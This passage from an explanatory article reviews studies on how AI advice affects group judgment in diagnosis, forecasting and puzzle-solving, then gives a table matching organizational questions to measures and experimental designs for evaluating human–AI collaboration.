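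Medical evidence supports keeping human and AI judgments separate. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians made the group substantially more accurate, because people and AI tend to make different errors. *Beyond AI advice* also found an advantage for independent judgments. As another remedy, Fügener and colleagues suggest giving different people different advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups in their study.

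The harm to groups isn't inevitable. *AI-augmented predictions* tested language-model assistants for forecasting and found no consistent evidence that they made the crowd less accurate by reducing diversity. This may be because people who chat with a model ask different questions and get different answers, whereas the advice Fügener and colleagues studied was more uniform. But one unusual forecasting question strongly affected the main results, and the lack of consistent evidence doesn't rule out harm.

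Groups that talk may also use an AI differently from individuals. In an experiment reported in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026), 22 students solved logic puzzles individually with a simulated AI, and 24 others worked with it in six groups of four. The AI was right on 13 of 19 puzzles. Groups appeared to rely on it less than individuals did, and discussion with other students improved performance more than the AI did. This evidence is weak because there were only six groups, but it suggests that discussion may protect some of the diversity that shared advice removes.

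CE_i can't detect any of this, because it scores each person separately. An organization that pools judgments has to measure the pooled result.

### Matching questions to measures

| Question | Measure | Required design |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI advice raise our average results? | Augmentation | Randomly assign people to work with or without the AI |
| Does human judgment add value beyond the AI? | Average score with AI minus AI-alone score | Score people with the AI, and the AI alone, on the same cases |
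| Is giving everyone the AI better than using only people or only the AI? | CE | Randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, and score the AI alone on the same cases |
| Is giving everyone the AI better than sorting people by skill? | Average CE_i | The same design as for CE, with enough cases per person to measure solo skill |
| Does this person work well with this AI? | That person's CE_i | Test the person repeatedly with and without the AI on comparable cases, and again after major updates |
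| Does interaction beat assigning each case to a person or the AI? | Score with interaction minus score under the best available assignment rule | Develop the rule from separate human and AI answers to past cases, then compare both methods on new cases |
| Does AI advice help when we pool several people's answers? | Error of the pooled answer with and without advice | Have several people judge each case in each condition, and also test adding the AI's answer separately |
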